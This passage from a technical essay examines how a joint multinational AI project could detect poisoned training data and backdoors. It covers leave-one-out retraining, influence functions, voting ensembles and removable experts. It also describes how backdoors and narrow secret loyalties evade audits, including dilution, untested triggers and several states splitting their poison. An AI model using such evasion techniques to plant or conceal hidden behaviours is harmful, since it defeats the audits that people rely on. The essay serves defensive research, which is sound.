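Members who aren't allowed to read a contributor's archive can still measure how it affects the model. In a *leave-one-contributor-out run*, the operator retrains the model without one contributor's data, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and compares the result with the full model. Suppose the full model gives a plum jam recipe when a prompt mentions Judge Quince, but the version trained without the provincial court archive answers normally. The archive must then have contained something the backdoor needed. Nobody has to read the court rulings to find this out, so the method suits medical records and texts in languages with few speakers.

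A project with 20 contributors would need 20 extra runs. If each took 20 weeks on the same machines, they would take almost eight years in total, so no joint project would do this with its largest model. Small models are more practical, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. On the same corpus, a model with 600 million parameters needs less than 1% as much compute as one with 70 billion. Training the smaller model once on the full corpus and 20 times with one contributor's data left out would add about 18% to the compute used for the main run.

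### Telling a real difference from chance

Two models trained on the same data will differ because their initial parameters and the order of the documents are random. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to this randomness. The operator can start both models from the same parameters, but removing a contribution changes which documents share a batch, and the two runs soon diverge. The members therefore need several runs with the contribution and several without it.

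Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a test score across repeated runs, and $d$ the true difference that a contribution makes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the members need about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs with the contribution and the same number without it. If scores typically vary by 0.3 points between repeats and the contribution also makes a difference of 0.3 points, that is 16 of each. Twenty contributors could share the same 16 full runs, but the total would still be 336. Even then, 20 comparisons with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly implicate one innocent contributor on average. Reducing the rate to 0.25% per comparison would raise the total to about 630.

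Tracing a strong backdoor takes far fewer runs. If the attack success rate falls from 90% to zero when one archive is left out, a single pair of models is convincing evidence. Weak backdoors are harder to trace. With the rare trigger and 32 attempts, Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter agents issued the hostile command on an average of 4.0% of prompts, and variation between repeats could easily hide a difference that small.

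### What takes the place of the missing text

If the operator drops a contribution that makes up 5% of the corpus, the new model trains on 5% fewer tokens. Almost any honest text will look useful in this comparison, because the alternative is no text. If the operator fills the gap by repeating other members' documents, the comparison measures whether the contribution improves the model more than repeating the other documents does. To learn whether the contribution is worse than it should be, the members would have to replace it with trusted text of the same kind in the same language, which probably doesn't exist for a small country's case law.

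The choice between removing data and changing its weight would matter even if training had no randomness. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough to calculate the effect of each training example exactly. The examples that had the most effect when removed were often not the ones that had the most effect when given a different weight. A leave-out run is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the members halved a contributor's share.

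A difference can also have an innocent cause. Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing facts from a corpus could correct a model's answers to other questions. Without text about Warsaw, for example, a model that had chosen Warsaw as the Czech capital may choose Prague instead. An improvement after removing Poland's data would not prove that anything was wrong with the data.

### A trigger that nobody tries

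The method's most serious weakness is that it reveals a backdoor only if the tests include the trigger. If no test mentions Judge Quince, the full model and the leave-out model will both answer questions about contract law normally. Repeating the runs won't expose the backdoor, and will only make the members more confident that the archive is harmless.

They could look for triggers in the contribution itself. For example, they could ask both models a question about every person named in the court archive and examine the answers that differ. This would take little compute with small models. But the answers would also differ for thousands of real judges, because the leave-out model was never trained on text about them, so someone would have to distinguish ordinary gaps in knowledge from strange behaviour. The search would also miss a trigger that doesn't appear in the poisoned text, as in the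 Winter Soldier attack.

Secret loyalties are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The models favoured the politician in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions. Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, which examine a model's answers but not its parameters. Audits with fixed prompts found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best one succeeded in only 17% of 30 attempts. An automated auditor that held whole conversations couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals unless it was told both the politician and the circumstances. The auditors could compare the altered models with clean ones, which is all that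 a leave-out run would allow, but this didn't help much.

A state that plants a loyalty will probably favour its own government, so members of a joint project, unlike these auditors, have an obvious list of names to try first when they test a contributor's data. Even the right name may not be enough to detect the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison to between 3% and 12.5% of the training data, the fixed prompts succeeded in at most 3% of attempts even when they named the politician.

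Reading the training data worked better. A language model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of concern. At the 12.5% poisoning rate, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, and this poison openly encouraged extreme acts, whereas Draganov and colleagues' covert poison got past judges that had been told exactly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger expect audits that examine a model's internal activity to do better than black-box ones, but they did not test any audits of that kind.

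### Small-scale tests and the 250 documents

To save more money, the operator might train its small models on a random 5% of each contribution. If a contribution contained 250 poisoned documents, the sample would include about 12. Souly and colleagues could not produce their gibberish backdoor with 100, so the small model would almost certainly look clean even though the full model had the backdoor. Even a 40% sample would include only about 100. Sampling keeps the poisoning rate the same, but for this backdoor the number of poisoned documents matters more. The contributor would have to plant about 5,000 for a 5% sample to include 250.

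The operator could instead include the whole contribution, with all 250 poisoned documents, in a small model's training data. A simple backdoor would probably appear, as it did in Souly and colleagues' smallest model, although this is less certain if the small model trains on trillions of tokens.

A more complicated backdoor could look much weaker in the small model than in the large one. With the ordinary trigger and 32 attempts, Hu and colleagues' attack succeeded about seven times as often in their largest model as in their smallest. Members who tested only a small model would badly underestimate the danger. Members could train models of three or four sizes and check whether the success rate rises with size. Each model would have to go through post-training, because that is when this backdoor became strong. Success with simple test backdoors would also be a poor guide to anything subtler.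 Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer a fixed trigger with a fixed phrase in fewer than 1,000 examples, but it needed about 60,000 to learn the secret loyalty.

### Two states that poison together

Suppose two contributors, A and B, each plant 250 documents with the same trigger, and 250 are enough to create a backdoor. Leaving out either contributor's data still leaves 250 of these documents, so the backdoor appears in every leave-out model and comparing the models doesn't identify A or B as a source.

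| Training run | A and B plant 250 each | A and B plant 125 each |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 500 left, backdoor | 250 left, backdoor |
| Without A | 250 left, backdoor | 125 left, uncertain |
| Without A and B | None left, no backdoor | None left, no backdoor |
| Only A, with trusted text | 250 left, backdoor | 125 left, uncertain |

The second column is uncertain because Souly and colleagues tested 100 and 250 documents but no number in between. If 125 are too few, leaving out either state's data removes the backdoor, and the comparison correctly implicates both states.

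The same thing happens even when contributors haven't conspired, if several sources contain the same information. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia, then trained a second model without the sentences that linked the two parts of each fact the first model had learned, such as Warsaw and Poland. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the original text fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model could evidently get many answers right from indirect evidence or by guessing well.

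Leaving out groups of contributors can expose collusion. Testing every pair among 20 contributors takes 190 runs, and testing every group of three takes 1,140. Leaving out random groups takes far fewer runs. If each run leaves out a random half of the contributors, a backdoor planted by two of them disappears only when both are missing, which happens in about 24% of runs. After 30 runs, the results would identify a guilty pair more than 99% of the time, provided that the members know the trigger and every run has a clear result.

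It may be even simpler to test each contributor's data separately. The operator would train one small model on trusted text plus A's data, another on trusted text plus B's, and so on. This takes only 20 runs and exposes any state that planted enough poison to work alone. Ordinary leave-one-out runs expose states whose poison works only in combination, so a project with the compute for 40 small runs would do well to use both methods. Three states that each planted 125 documents might still go undetected, because one state's documents would be too few to work alone, and leaving out any one state would still leave enough from the other two.

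### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one document had been missing from its training, without training it again. For a document $z$ and a prompt with its answer $q$, the score is

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ describes how the model's loss on a text changes as its parameters change, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. The score is high if the adjustments that make the document more likely also make the answer more likely. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a smooth valley, which is rarely true of a language model. $H$ is also far too large to calculate exactly, so every practical method approximates it or leaves it out.

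Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether these scores find the right documents. They removed all the text with a certain property from a corpus and trained a second model on the rest, to confirm that the first model's ability had come from the removed text. Then they checked whether the scores ranked that text highly. They trained their models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property. For another, the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences perfectly. For facts, it was at most 35%. When the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, a typical high-ranking sentence mentioned only Paris or only France. The study did not test poisoned data, but its warning about unwarranted blame applies strongly to a project that might accuse a government on the basis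 of these scores.

Tests with poisoned data have had better results, though only in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a backdoor that made it answer science questions wrongly. It worked on 80.9% of triggered prompts, counting one answer per prompt. They then ranked the training examples with TracIn, which compares the examples' effects at several saved copies of the model. When they measured effects on the model's score for the wrong answer, 94.7% of the top 5% of examples were poisoned, compared with 56.8% when they used the more common measure, the loss over the whole response. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking and retraining cut the attack success rate to about 5%, with little effect on normal accuracy.

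*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that a method using the model's internal representations detected poisoned examples almost perfectly in a set of 5,000, 5% of which were poisoned. Both studies started from a prompt that set off the backdoor. Attribution can therefore help members find the source of a behaviour they have already seen, but it won't uncover a hidden trigger.

Attribution doesn't reduce the model's capability, because it leaves the model unchanged, but it takes a lot of computing. Calculating $\nabla L$ for a document takes about as much work as training on it, so scoring the whole corpus would take roughly as much computing as another training run. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples based on 5 million sentences. In a corpus of 260 million documents, even 5 million whole documents would include only about five of 250 poisoned ones. The members would also want to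 confirm any important result by retraining without the suspected documents. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, that step took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on one GPU.

### Separate models that vote

Instead of searching for poison, the operator could train the model in a way that limits how much any document can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided a training set into separate parts, trained an image classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A poisoned image lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, nobody can change the result by adding or removing up to

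$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training examples. This is a mathematical guarantee, and it holds against an adaptive poisoner. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors with triggers as well.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from much less of it. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, using 50 parts gave 70% accuracy and protected at least half of the test answers against nine added or removed images. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the protection fell to five images, since weaker classifiers agree less often. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is still close to the best protection possible, if each part's model learns from its data as efficiently as any method can.

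Language models are harder to protect this way because they write one token after another, and a change to any token affects the ones after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguished preventing any change to an answer from preventing a particular harmful change. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent using software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the typical test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool, well above the 50 to 90 that were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo.

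The voting agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Guarantees against any change were much weaker. With 20 parts, basic voting protected only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single poisoned example.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real attack that poisoned 10% of a preference dataset. Measured by single answers, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against an ordinary model and at most 5.7% against 20 voting copies. However, all the copies started from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could have affected every vote. Extending the method to pretraining would make the models much less capable. If the operator divided 15 trillion tokens into 500 parts, each model would learn from 30 billion, about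 a tenth of what CENIA used just to adapt Llama for Latin America.

A joint project could divide the data by contributor instead of at random, so that each state controlled exactly one vote, however many poisoned documents it supplied. With 20 models and a vote of 16 to 4, the result would be safe against any five dishonest contributors, even if they colluded. But if someone asked about Icelandic law, the one model trained on Icelandic rulings would probably be outvoted by the 19 that weren't. Voting protects the members by limiting each one's influence, but this also excludes knowledge that only one member can supply, and the main reason for inviting members to contribute is to gain that knowledge.

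### Components that the members can switch off

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, has tried to keep that knowledge while separating the data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each data owner starts from the same public model, adds a component called an expert, and trains the expert on its own data while the public part stays frozen. The operator then combines the experts into one model, and a router selects which of them process each token.

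Removing an expert removes its owner's data from the model, because no other expert trained on it. The members would get a leave-one-contributor-out model without another training run, and could remove any combination of experts in the same way. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

The loss in capability was moderate. A version with public data and three experts averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, up from 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 with about twice the computing, and 46.3 with the same amount. The 47.8 was achieved with an optional step in which data owners choose public documents for tuning the router. A cautious project would skip this step, because it gives each owner some influence over a shared part of the model. The score would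 then be 46.7.

Shi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could extract an owner's documents from the combined model. With ten attempts per document, they recovered 0.7% of the mathematical texts they tried, compared with 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. They reported no experiments with poisoned data. A poisoned expert would presumably still respond to its trigger whenever the router used it, and members would still have to know the trigger to see what changed when they switched that expert off. If each state trained its own expert, it could also tamper with the parameters directly, which no check on documents would reveal. The operator should therefore train the experts itself on the committed data wherever the law allows.

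Removable experts would also allow a check while the model is in use. For sensitive work, the software could answer each prompt twice, once with all the experts and once without the one that contributed most to the first answer. If a prompt mentioned Judge Quince, only the first answer would contain a jam recipe, even if no tester had thought of the name. The answers would also often differ for good reasons, and the check would double the computation. Nobody seems to have tried this against a real backdoor.

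*FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some full-size experts with much smaller ones that members can still switch on and off. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model separate experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. The model averaged 49.1, compared with 50.5 for one retrained on everything together, and they could replace one expert without retraining the others.

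Morrison and colleagues found that post-training worked badly when all the shared layers were frozen, as in FlexOlmo, so they let each expert's training change some of those layers and then averaged the resulting versions. Switching off an expert in the combined model would therefore leave part of its owner's influence behind, possibly including a backdoor. If the operator had kept the separately trained versions, it could average them again without the suspect one and retrain the router. The router needed only 5% of the fine-tuning data, so this would take far less compute than a new training run.
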